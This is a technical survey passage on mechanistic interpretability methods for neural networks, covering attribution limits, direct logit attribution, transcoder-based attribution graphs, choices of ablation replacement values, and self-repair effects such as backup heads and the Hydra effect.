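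Suppose a user wants to know whether the output rises or falls as one feature increases near its current value, and decides using only the attribution. Let sensitivity and specificity be the rates at which the user's rule is guaranteed to recognise each behaviour, whichever model it meets. The theorem states that

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity},$$

which a coin toss already achieves. It holds for any two rival behaviours under two conditions. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline must include values outside that neighbourhood. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine either behaviour nearby with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet the second condition, while linear models do not, and for them attributions work.

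Let $f(t) = t$ and $g(t) = \min(3t,\, 2 - t)$ be two functions of a single feature, with a baseline of 0 and a current value of 1. Both functions are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the current value, so a method that satisfies completeness must give the feature a score of 1 for each. Yet increasing the feature slightly raises $f$ and lowers $g$. The plain gradient distinguishes them because it is 1 for $f$ and −1 for $g$. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that gradients can always be used to distinguish sensitive models from insensitive ones if the changes are small enough.

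This result concerns the worst case, and training might rarely produce functions like $g$. To find out, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They tested whether attribution methods could tell if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing. Gradients and two other local methods sometimes did better on simple tabular data, but every method was close to chance on images.

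The scores are still correct despite the theorem. For both $f$ and $g$, a score of 1 is the difference between the current output and the baseline output. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the feature and running the model repeatedly to learn how it behaves near the current input.

### Direct logit attribution

Since each logit in a transformer is a sum with one term per component, researchers can also score components without gradients. Direct logit attribution uses a component's term as its score, computed from the component's output $o_c$ and the unembedding vector $u_v$ of a token $v$:

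$$\text{DLA}_c(v) = \frac{o_c \cdot u_v}{s},$$

where $s$ is the normalisation factor from the actual run. The arithmetic is exact. Trouble starts if a researcher takes the score as the component's effect on the answer, because a later component may have read the vector and subtracted it again.

In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) found attention heads in a four-layer language model erasing much of an earlier head's output. They tracked how much of a head's output $b$ remained in the residual stream $a$ by computing $a \cdot b / \lVert b \rVert^2$, which is 1 if all of it is present and 0 if none is. For one head in the first layer, the ratio stayed near 1 until the third layer's attention heads ran, then dropped to 0.12. Six of those eight heads wrote in the opposite direction and together removed about 91% of the early head's output.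 When they hid that output from the six heads, the ratio stayed at 0.91, so the six heads were responding to it.

The early head and the six erasing heads therefore get large scores of opposite sign. Across random text, the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of the early head's apparent contribution to the logit difference between the top two tokens. Janiak and colleagues also wrote four prompts on which the early head seemed important. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model completes with "bottom". Direct logit attribution gave the head a score favouring "bottom" over "top". That score hardly changed when the researchers fed the head unrelated text instead, so the head could not have been using the prompt to work out the answer. The scores of four other high-scoring heads changed sharply, as expected.

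Janiak and colleagues chose these prompts because the answers matched what the head always writes, and they studied one head in one small model, so the example doesn't show how common the problem is. They recommend averaging over prompts with different answers, which can cancel a constant contribution like this one, and checking important scores with activation patching.

### Attribution graphs

The scores so far rate components one at a time. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) aims to trace whole chains of steps. MLP blocks make this hard because their neurons often respond to many unrelated things and their nonlinear functions complicate any attribution that passes through them. The paper therefore replaces the blocks with a cross-layer transcoder. A transcoder is a model trained to predict an MLP block's output from its input using a small number of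 active features. In the cross-layer version, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

When the largest transcoder, with 10 million features, replaced every MLP block in an 18-layer language model, the most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts. The test left out easy prompts, on which the original model was at least 80% confident. Errors also build up across layers because each layer receives the slightly wrong output of the layers before it.

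For any single prompt, they therefore built a local replacement model. It includes an error term at each layer and token, equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's version. It also keeps the attention patterns and normalisation factors at the values they had in the original run. The input to each feature is then a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

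where $a_s$ is the activation of the source feature and $w_{s \to t}$ is the total weight of the linear paths to the target. These contributions are the edges of an attribution graph. For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", the graph shows features for the three remaining words leading to features that promote their first letters. Anthropic also used such graphs to argue that its model Claude 3.5 Haiku plans rhymes in advance.

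The local replacement model reproduces the original's output exactly only because the error terms supply whatever the transcoder missed. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that this agreement holds only for the given input. A useless transcoder would match just as well, with nearly everything in the error terms. Researchers therefore report how much of the graph's influence comes through features. The replacement score counts influence that reaches the output from the input tokens without starting at an error term. In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, it was 0.61, while the completeness score, which is more lenient because it gives partial credit, was 0.80. The open-source library *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports about 0.8 and 0.95 for GPT-2 and a small Llama model.

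Ameisen and colleagues describe several cases where the graph misses the main step. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't explain why attention went to that word, because it takes attention as given. On a multiple-choice question, the graph shows the model copying the letter "B" but not how it identified B as the right answer. When a request for malware was written in scrambled letters, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms. The graphs also show only active features by default, so they leave out any feature whose suppression led to the answer.

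### Right outputs by other steps

Even a transcoder that reproduces a network's outputs exactly can compute them differently. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, trained transcoders to imitate a network that takes the absolute value of each number in its input. On random data, the transcoder found the network's own solution. He then repeated one example, with 1 in the first three positions and 0 elsewhere, until it made up 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned an extra feature that detected this whole example and produced the answer for it, although the original network treats the example like any other. The training objective favoured the extra feature because using one memorised feature is sparser than using three general ones.

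Cross-layer transcoders have more room for such shortcuts. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this on a hand-built network that computes "exactly one of $a$ and $b$ is true, and exactly one of $c$ and $d$ is true". The network's first layer compares the inputs within each pair, and its second layer combines the results. A longer write-up of the work reports that the transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly on all 16 possible inputs without ever activating a second-layer feature. Eight first-layer features served as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly. Deleting the second-layer neuron breaks the original network, so the network does use the step that the transcoder skipped. Ordinary transcoders, each trained to imitate one layer, recovered that step.

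The sparsity penalty creates this incentive. Once a feature is active, writing to more layers adds little to the penalty. If it writes equally strongly to $N$ layers, the size of its combined output vector grows only as $\sqrt{N}$, whereas the penalty for separate features in each layer would grow about as $N$. In GPT-2 small, the cross-layer transcoder's first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, an imbalance that ordinary transcoders did not show.

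The two kinds of transcoder can also lead to different explanations of a real model. When Gemma 2 2B recites the MIT software licence, general features for lists of present-tense verbs appear to help predict "sell" in ordinary transcoders, while in the cross-layer transcoder the prediction looks closer to pure memorisation. Steering the verb features changed "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on an invented licence, which suggests that the model uses them. But nobody knows the true circuit, and the memorisation account could be right, according to the write-up. One reader objected that such differences matter only if they lead to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and suggested testing the toy network on numbers other than the two it was built for.

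### Testing replacements against the original

Agreement on outputs is the easiest check, but researchers sometimes infer too much from it. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) found no circuit of a certain kind in a small model. It ruled out a poor replacement as the reason because the replacement's top token matched the original's 98.7% of the time. But the lookup table in the toy network matched 100% of the time and still lacked a step. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes the general point that two mechanisms with the same outputs pass such a test equally well.

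*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compares the two more closely using the Jacobian, the gradients of every output of a layer with respect to every input. In the later layers of Gemma 3 4B, keeping only the most active neurons matched the original Jacobian at least as well as the full transcoder did. Most of the transcoder's agreement came from features that closely copied single neurons, and its other features varied more between training runs. With a small trained correction, the pruned MLP also predicted the model's output distribution better than transcoders did, even though it reproduced the original MLP outputs less accurately. Some of what transcoders reconstruct therefore seems to have little effect on the model's behaviour.

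A Jacobian mismatch is not conclusive evidence against a transcoder, however. Olah used Jacobian matching to remove the memorised feature from his toy transcoder, but he would not expect a perfect match in a real model. If a network spreads each feature over several neurons that also serve other features, its Jacobian will contain small terms that a good explanation should leave out. Transcoders have also outperformed neurons and sparse autoencoders in some tests. When Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for detectors of particular two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature fired on the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, while the best neuron almost never did. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), a testbed whose true MLP vectors are known, transcoders recovered those vectors considerably better than sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct a layer's output without using its input.

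*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes another check. Researchers can replace MLP blocks one at a time, all together with each given the original model's clean input, or all together with errors passing from layer to layer. A replacement that copies each block's computation exactly should give similar results all three ways. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 MLP blocks in an image generator together, without error terms. The pictures kept their composition and style but differed in textures and small objects.

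Interventions on the original model are stronger evidence, because a false graph will tend to predict effects that do not occur. Ameisen and colleagues deleted features one by one on 20 prompts and measured the change in later features. The changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence shown in the graphs. They also applied the same disturbances to the original model and the local replacement model. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

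These experiments are not a fully independent test of the graph. With attention frozen, the direct effect of one feature on the next follows almost automatically from the weights, so only the later, indirect effects test the graph. Ameisen and colleagues usually disturbed groups of features, checked only the direction of the effect, and chose the layer where intervening had the largest effect. Setting features to zero was often not enough to change the model's answer, so they had to push them to negative multiples of their normal values. They treat the graphs as a source of hypotheses and say that the circuits may be accurate only "at a very coarse level".

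## Choosing what to put in a deleted component's place

Intervening on the original network avoids the approximations of attribution, but it requires choosing a replacement for whatever is deleted. Later layers use each component's output in their calculations, so the network cannot run with an input missing. To delete, or ablate, an attention head, an experimenter has to replace the head's output with another vector. The measured effect therefore depends on both the original vector and its replacement.

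Ordinary training does nothing to make a zero output represent the absence of information. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero "an arbitrary value to the model". A head may output roughly the same large vector on every input, and training will have adjusted the later layers to it. Setting the head's output to zero removes that vector along with any information about the particular input.

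### The common replacements

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) write $M_A(x, a)$ for the network's output on input $x$ when component $A$ has the value $a$ instead of its usual value $A(x)$. The methods differ only in the value they use for $a$. In the table, $X'$ is another input drawn at random from the same dataset.

| Ablation | Value of $a$ | What it leaves in place |
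|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | Nothing |
| Mean | $\mathbb{E}[A(X')]$ | The component's average over the dataset |
| Gaussian noise | $A(x) + Z$, with $Z$ random | A blurred version of the original |
| Resample | $A(X')$ | A real activation, but one that describes another input |
| Counterfactual | $A(\pi(x))$, where $\pi(x)$ is an edited copy of $x$ | Whatever $x$ and the edited copy share |
| Optimal | $a^*$, the constant that does least damage | No information about $x$ |

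Researchers often add the noise to the embeddings of key words in the prompt, rather than to a component deeper in the network. The optimal constant is

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_X\, \mathcal{L}\big(M_A(X, a),\, M(X)\big),$$

where $M(X)$ is the intact network's output and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the two predictions differ.

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits an activation into an average and a deviation, $A(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$. Zero ablation removes both parts, and mean ablation removes only $\delta(x)$. Resampling keeps $\mu$ and replaces $\delta(x)$ with another input's deviation.

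A component's mean output depends on the dataset used to compute it. Suppose a head signals on every indirect object identification (IOI) prompt that the answer is a name. If we replace its output with its mean over IOI prompts, the signal stays and the head looks useless. If we use zero, or its mean over ordinary web text, the signal disappears and the head looks important. Both results are valid, but they measure different things. The first measures how the head helps the model distinguish one IOI prompt from another, given that the model is already doing the task. The second also includes how the head helps the model recognize that it should look for a name.

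### A worked example

Suppose a component outputs $a = 5 + s$, where $s$ is $+1$ on half of all inputs and $-1$ on the other half. A later unit computes $|a - 5|$. The component only outputs 4 or 6, so the unit outputs 1 on every input.

| Ablation | Value of $a$ | Unit's output | Conclusion it invites |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 or 6 | 1 | |
| Zero | 0 | 5 | The component matters a great deal |
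| Mean | 5 | 0 | The component's variation matters |
| Noise, with three times the component's standard deviation | Anything | About 2.5 on average | The component matters |
| Resample | 4 or 6 | 1 | The component does not matter |
| Optimal | 4 or 6 | 1 | The component does not matter |

Zero ablation has a large effect because it removes the constant 5, which is the same for every input and could just as well have been built into the unit. Mean ablation keeps the 5 but sets $s$ to 0, a value it never has, so the unit outputs 0, which it never does in normal operation. This can happen because the mean of natural activations need not itself be natural, just as the average of the points on a ring lies in the hole.

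Resampling correctly shows that the sign of $s$ makes no difference to this unit. But the output of 1 depends on $s$ having size 1, and every resampled value has that size, so resampling doesn't show that the network could do without the component.

Mean ablation makes more sense if the later unit computes $a - 5$. Its normal output is then $+1$ or $-1$, and replacing $a$ with its mean gives 0, the best single guess under squared error. Li and Janson show that the mean is the best constant whenever the rest of the network responds linearly to the activation, with coefficients independent of it. Real networks are highly nonlinear, so the mean can be arbitrarily poor.

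### Noise, replaced names and metrics

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) contains the most detailed comparison of noise with natural replacements. Zhang and Nanda corrupted a prompt, restored one component's activation from the clean run, and measured how much this recovered the right answer. They corrupted "The Eiffel Tower is in" either by adding noise to the subject's embeddings, with three times the embeddings' standard deviation, or by replacing "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum".

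Earlier experiments with noise had located factual recall in the early to middle MLP layers of GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small. Zhang and Nanda restored five neighbouring MLP layers at a time at the subject's last token. Recovery peaked clearly around layer 16 when they used noise, but the peak was barely visible when they replaced the subject instead. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times lower with replaced subjects than with noise.

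They then corrupted the second "John" in 500 IOI prompts and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. When they measured effects by the probability of the right name, each kind of corruption detected six of the 13 heads they were looking for, but not the same six. Noise missed all three name movers, while replacement found one. Noise also gave a negative effect for one head that Wang and colleagues had found to be helpful.

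Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise breaks the mechanism they were trying to measure. On clean prompts, the name mover heads put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the right name. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" made them attend to "John", because that was now the right answer. With noise, they put 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the S-inhibition heads recovered only 0.49 of the normal logit difference with noise, compared with 1.04 with replaced names. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative and do not dismiss results obtained with noise. On some arithmetic tasks, replacement gave the sharper peaks.

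The choice of which word to corrupt also affects which components a technique finds. Corrupting the second "John" removes the signal that the name is repeated. When the first two names were corrupted instead, which removes the names that the name mover heads copy, almost every technique found all three of those heads.

The measured effect also depends on the metric. When subjects were replaced in GPT-2 XL, the last subject token had 4.33 times the effect of the middle subject tokens measured by probability, but only 1.22 times measured by logit difference. Probability can also hide components that hurt performance. In the IOI task, the right name had an average probability of 0.03 after replacement, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by 0.03 at most. One of the two negative name movers lowered it by 0.022, which fell short of the detection threshold of 0.027, but the head was detected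 using logit difference. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing words and measuring logit difference, which also cancels out the effect of any head that raises the logits of all names equally.

### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson separate two reasons why replacing a component can hurt performance. Deletion removes information about the input that the network needed. Spoofing inserts false information, which makes the network treat the input as a different one or gives later layers contradictory information of a kind that did not occur in training. A measure of the component's importance should count only the harm from deletion.

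Suppose a classifier with two possible inputs and two labels relies entirely on one component. Without that component's information, a sensible classifier would give each label a probability of ½, for a log loss of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. If we instead insert the component's activation from the other input, the classifier gives the wrong label a probability of 1 and the loss is infinite, nearly all of it due to spoofing, the false information we inserted.

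Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation all use replacement values that are independent of the current input, so all four delete the same information. Li and Janson prove that optimal ablation does the least damage of any such method, because a random replacement is a mixture of constants and can't do better on average than the best constant in it. They therefore attribute any extra damage from another method to spoofing. They approximate the optimal constant $a^*$ by starting from the mean and adjusting it with gradient descent.

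They tested each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks on the IOI task.

| Ablation | Optimal ablation's damage as a share of this method's (median) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |
| Counterfactual | 88.9% | 1 |

For the median component, nearly nine tenths of the damage from zero ablation came from the zero itself. In tests of whole circuits with 1,000 connections, optimal ablation of everything outside the circuit gave 88% lower loss than resampling. The correlations matter more for a researcher who only wants to know which components are important, and zero ablation does much worse on them than mean ablation. Li and Janson use counterfactual ablation as the reference because its edited prompts keep most of the original words and so cause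 few contradictions. But it needs a suitable edit for every prompt, and the edited copy can still reveal information about the original.

They also repeated the factual recall experiment on GPT-2 XL with an optimised constant in place of the subject's embeddings. Restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, compared with a highest peak of 20.2% with noise. For windows centred on layers 15 to 23, average recovery was 1.7%, compared with 7.0% with noise. The higher peak is less surprising because they trained the constant to maximise recovery. That training cannot explain the lower recovery in the middle layers, which suggests sharper localisation.

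### When the choice makes little difference

In many models, zero and mean ablation agree closely. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) ablated the 1% of units most associated with each of a range of grammatical phenomena. The resulting accuracy drops under the two methods correlated at 0.988 to 0.999 in the Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, but at 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2. In the models with high correlations, average activations were close to zero, so the two methods inserted nearly the same value. GPT-2's averages often differed substantially from zero. Much of the field's evidence about interpretability methods, including the IOI work, comes from GPT-2, where the choice between zero and mean ablation mattered most.

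*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) found similar agreement in Llama-3.1-8B. Zero-ablating the five heads most important for school mathematics problems lowered the score by 40.6, and mean-ablating them lowered it by 36.3. Ablating five random heads lowered it by about 6.

Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, propose replacing a component's activation with its most common value, which they call peak ablation. In the worked example this would be 4 or 6, values that the component does produce. When they ablated a random half of the attention neurons in Mistral 7B, next-token accuracy fell from 60.1% to 51.3% with peak values, 49.7% with means and 48.0% with zeros. With resampling it fell to between 17.9% and 27.0%, but they took those activations from random characters, random tokens and generated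 text, which is a harsher test than resampling from ordinary prompts. Zeros did better than peak values in the language model RoBERTa with 90% of neurons ablated, keeping 11.2% accuracy compared with 6.4%.

The choice of replacement also affects how well other methods appear to work. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) reports that gradient-based attribution methods that perform well when the test replaces activations with those from another input do much worse when it replaces them with zeros. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats zero, mean and resample ablation as different doses of one intervention.

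### Resampling or a fitted constant

The appendix to *Causal scrubbing*, a proposal for testing explanations of a network, argues for resampling. Training never constrained what the network does when a component is set to an unnatural value, such as its mean, so the result may be an accident. For example, a component might be irrelevant to a prediction, except that its mean happens to push the prediction upwards. Mean ablation will then appear to hurt performance where the network already guesses too high and improve it where the network guesses too low. Resampling avoids this bias by using random natural values.

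Resampling has drawbacks too. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) replaced the output of whole attention layers with activations from 15 other prompts. On average, this removed the layer's direct effect on the answer, but individual replacements varied widely, so a single draw can be misleading. Li and Janson also point out that components are so closely related that almost any replacement, even a natural activation, creates a combination the network has never produced. In their view, the relevant test is whether later layers respond to the new value as false information.

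Some researchers still prefer to replace a component's output with zeros. In preliminary experiments for *Thinking Sparks!*, mean ablation often barely distinguished one group of heads from another, so the main experiments used zeros. The paper therefore interprets a large effect only as evidence that performance depends on the heads when they are removed completely. *How to use and interpret activation patching* recommends usually swapping in activations from other prompts, and trying a range of prompts because each reveals something different.

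The main worry about optimal ablation is that it can understate a component's importance. *Causal scrubbing* describes a toy network with three modules, which normally uses M1 and M2 but has learned to use M3 whenever M2 outputs zero. Zero ablation of M2 does little damage, so M2 looks irrelevant. Resampling M2 does considerable damage, because M3 stays inactive and the network relies on false information from M2. Optimising the constant would give zero, or something equally harmless, so M2 would again look irrelevant.

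Li and Janson acknowledge that their method may activate mechanisms the network did not previously use for the task. They consider this unlikely for complex tasks, since keeping spare mechanisms would waste the network's capacity. But GPT-2 small has eight backup name movers for a task as narrow as IOI.

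## Compensation after a component is deleted

When an experimenter deletes a component, later components receive a different input and may change what they do. The measured effect of the deletion includes those changes, so a component can contribute a great deal to the output and still look dispensable if later components compensate for its loss.

### Direct and total effect

Suppose head A adds 3 to the correct answer's margin over its main rival. Head B, in a later layer, reads A's output and subtracts a third of whatever A added. Together they contribute 3 − 1 = 2. If we delete A, B has nothing to subtract, so both heads contribute 0 and the margin falls by only 2.

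The direct effect of A is 3, the loss if every other component kept its original output. Its total effect is 2, the loss when the outputs of later components can change in response. Direct logit attribution estimates the direct effect, while ordinary deletion measures the total effect. If B cancelled everything A added, the total effect would be 0 even though A was active.

A different arrangement gives the same measurements. Suppose the model has a head C instead of B, and C contributes nothing while A is working but adds 1 when A's output is missing.

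| Later head | Margin with A | Margin without A | Direct effect of A | Total effect of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, which subtracts a third of A's output | 3 − 1 = 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| C, which adds 1 only when A is missing | 3 + 0 = 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Researchers use the term self-repair both when a later head normally erases the signal from component A and when a later head replaces that signal after A is deleted. McGrath and colleagues illustrate these cases with two toy models, one for each. We can't tell from the total effect of deleting A which kind of head comes after it.

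### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues discovered the eight backup name movers in their indirect object identification (IOI) circuit by knocking out the three name movers. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment and summed the direct effects of each group of heads on the logit difference between the two names.

| Heads | Intact model | Name movers deleted |
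|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | +2.52 | 0 |
| 8 backup name movers | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| 133 other heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |
| Logit difference of the whole model | 2.57 | 2.29 |

The whole model's figure also includes MLP blocks and embeddings, so the columns don't add up exactly. Removing heads with a direct effect of 2.52 lowered the logit difference by only 0.28. The contribution of the eight backups rose by 1.11 and that of the other heads by 1.16, so the backups provided only about half of the heads' compensation. The other heads include the two negative name movers, which normally lower the correct name's logit.

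Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout caused the compensation. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, which could lead the network to develop backup components. McGrath and colleagues still found compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family that was trained without dropout. For each of 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", they deleted one layer at a time and compared the direct effects of all later layers before and after the deletion.

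"The Hydra Effect" (McGrath et al., 2023) compares the total effect of deleting a layer with that layer's direct effect on the output. McGrath et al. expected the total effect to be at least as large, because a deletion should also disrupt later layers. For most prompts and layers, it was smaller. In the paper's examples, deleting one attention layer made a later one contribute more, which the paper calls the Hydra effect after the monster that grows new heads.

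Late MLP blocks also responded. In the intact model they often lowered the logit of the most likely token, and they lowered it less after the attention layer promoting that token was deleted. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The balance between them shifted with depth. For deletions at layer 23 of 32, nearly all of the response came from MLP blocks, and the deleted layer's direct effect accounted for 92% of the variation in the response. The MLP blocks behaved like head B, so much of the Hydra effect is weaker suppression of the most likely token.

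### Copy suppression, anti-erasure and rescaling

One of GPT-2 small's negative name movers, head 10.7 (head 7 in layer 10), also resembles head B. McDougall and colleagues found that it suppresses whichever token the model is currently predicting, a behaviour they called copy suppression. If an experimenter deletes the heads that promote a name, head 10.7 has less to suppress. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) attribute part of the backup behaviour in the IOI task to copy suppression.

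Rushing and Nanda looked for compensation in ordinary text instead of a narrow task. In Pythia-1B, for example, they replaced the output of one attention head at a time with its output on unrelated text, over a million tokens of the model's training data. They defined

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing that contribution lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

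Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair when results were averaged over the 2% of tokens on which each head's direct effect was largest. The repair was usually incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens, the model did better without the head.

Some of the compensation comes from arithmetic. Before the unembedding, a normalisation step called LayerNorm divides the residual stream by a factor $S$ proportional to its size. Deleting a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the new factor $S'$ is lower and everything that remains counts for more. If nothing but this step comes after the head, then

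$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

If the logit is 10, the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02 and the lost direct effect is 0.5, the logit changes by 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31. Rescaling offsets 0.19 of the loss, even though no other component changes its output. For one head in Pythia-160M, the ratio was above 1 on 91% of the selected tokens with resampling, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation.

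Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm makes up for about 30% of a deleted head's direct effect across many layers, though their discussion also describes this figure as a share of self-repair. They limited each token's value to between 0 and 100% because the unrestricted averages were too extreme to interpret. They warn that the result could instead mean that LayerNorm's rescaling exceeds the direct effect on about 30% of tokens, and they treat it as evidence that the mechanism exists without claiming a precise size.

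Rushing and Nanda also traced compensation to individual neurons in the last MLP block. Some neurons had been partly cancelling the deleted head's contribution and cancelled less once it was gone, which they call anti-erasure. In Llama-7B, on over 40% of the selected tokens, the neuron that compensated most, out of 11,008 in the block, made up for 10% of one head's direct effect. Different neurons did this on different prompts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the tokens they examined.

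Selecting the strongest neurons after each deletion can exaggerate their role. About 40% of the neurons changed slightly, in both directions, so the largest positive changes can add up to more than the whole block's compensation. Rushing and Nanda acknowledge this. They consider anti-erasure a partial explanation of self-repair and doubt that any single explanation is enough.

They are less worried about how compensation affects circuit discovery. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so an important head may still rank near the top even if deletion understates its effect. Components near the cut-off are more likely to be misranked, since compensation can differ between heads.

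### From deletion to dose

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* proposes a single explanation for compensation. It argues that compensating components already respond to a component before it is deleted, as head B does, and that each responds in proportion to the signal it receives. A single deletion cannot test this, so the paper varies the signal in steps.

They paired true statements with false ones that differ only in the final fact, and asked a model whether each was true. Let a component have activation $a$ on one statement and $a'$ on its partner. With midpoint $m = (a + a')/2$ and contrast $\Delta = a' - a$, setting the component to a value $v$ gives a dose of

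$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}.$$

A dose of 1 is the original activation, −1 is the partner's activation, and 0 is the midpoint between them. If a neuron's activation is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, replacing the 6 with 4 gives a dose of 0. Replacing it with zero gives a dose of −2, well past the false statement's activation. Replacing an activation with zero can give a different dose for another pair. Mean ablation gives a dose close to 0 on average in a balanced dataset, but it reached doses as large as 5.1 on pairs with little contrast.

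The researchers identified a core of one or two neurons in each of the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Setting the core to its partner's activations removed 53% to 57% of the model's combined margin on true and false statements. They then examined 81 later directions, mostly single neurons, chosen because their weights promote or suppress words related to truth.

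To measure the contribution $E_r$ of a direction $r$, they held the core at a given dose, replaced $r$'s activation with the value it takes on the partner statement, and recorded how much the margin fell. On the partner statement, the core received the same dose relative to its own activation. The proposed law is

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda.$$

Here $\text{own}_r$ is the contribution at dose 0, and $\gamma_r$ is the change per unit of dose. The researchers call a direction a counterweight if $\gamma_r$ is negative, meaning it contributes more as the core's signal weakens, and a relay if $\gamma_r$ is positive. If A's contribution in the opening example goes from 3 at dose 1 to −3 at dose −1, B contributes $-\lambda$, so $\text{own}_B = 0$ and $\gamma_B = -1$. One counterweight in Gemma went from −2.1 in the intact model to +1.1 at dose −1, changing from opposing the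 right answer to supporting it.

Of the 81 directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. This test shows only that a direction responds to the core, and a direction with a curved response could pass it. To check whether the responses were linear, the researchers fitted a line for each direction at doses 1, 0 and −1, then predicted its contributions at the held-out doses ½ and −½. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variance, depending on the model, and the median error was 9% of a direction's range.

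A smooth curve can also pass this test, because the held-out doses lie between the fitted ones. By the researchers' measure, joining neighbouring measurements gave about a quarter of the line's error and a quadratic gave about a sixth, so the true responses curve slightly. The responses level off beyond dose −1, and the researchers claim the law only for doses between −1 and 1.

Rescaling by the final normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the changes checked. This is consistent with Rushing and Nanda's larger estimate, because swapping in a partner's activation doesn't necessarily shrink the residual stream as a deletion does.

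They also tested the law on the IOI circuit, using two name movers as the core and 300 pairs of prompts. Seven of the ten later-layer heads they tested followed the law, and all seven were counterweights: five backup name movers, the third name mover and head 10.7. Head 10.7 had by far the steepest slope, −0.89, while the backups ranged from −0.02 to −0.13. "Counterweight" refers only to the slope here, so the term can include a backup that supports the right name in the intact model and supports it more strongly when the name movers weaken.

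Two backups had slopes too close to zero to distinguish from no response. The last of the ten heads, a negative name mover, had a curved response that became nearly straight when the researchers also controlled head 10.7. The count of seven passing heads depends somewhat on the method. All ten pass under another way of choosing the replacement activations. If the measurements at dose 1 are left out, two of the seven fail, and one head passes that the core cannot affect because it sits in an earlier layer. The main experiments cover only one true-or-false task, with the answer read at one token.

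### Deleting the main circuit first

Conditional co-ablation uses compensation to find components that ordinary deletion misses. The user supplies a main set $S$, such as the three name movers, and the method asks which other components become more important without it:

1. Run the intact model and record its logits.
2. Delete each candidate by itself and measure how much the logits change.
3. Delete all of $S$, then delete each candidate as well, and measure the further change.
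4. Subtract the result of step 2 from that of step 3, and rank the candidates by the difference.

In symbols, the score of a candidate $u$ is

$$V\big(z_S - z_{S \cup \{u\}}\big) - V\big(z_\varnothing - z_{\{u\}}\big),$$

where $z_M$ is the vector of logits after deleting the set $M$. $V$ is the variance of the change across the vocabulary, weighted by the intact model's probabilities and averaged over prompts. The method doesn't need to know the right answers. For the 141 candidate heads in GPT-2 small, it takes 283 runs per prompt besides the intact one.

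The subtraction gives a score of zero to any head that is equally important with and without $S$. Gong and colleagues used AUROC to measure how well different scores rank the eight known backups above other heads.

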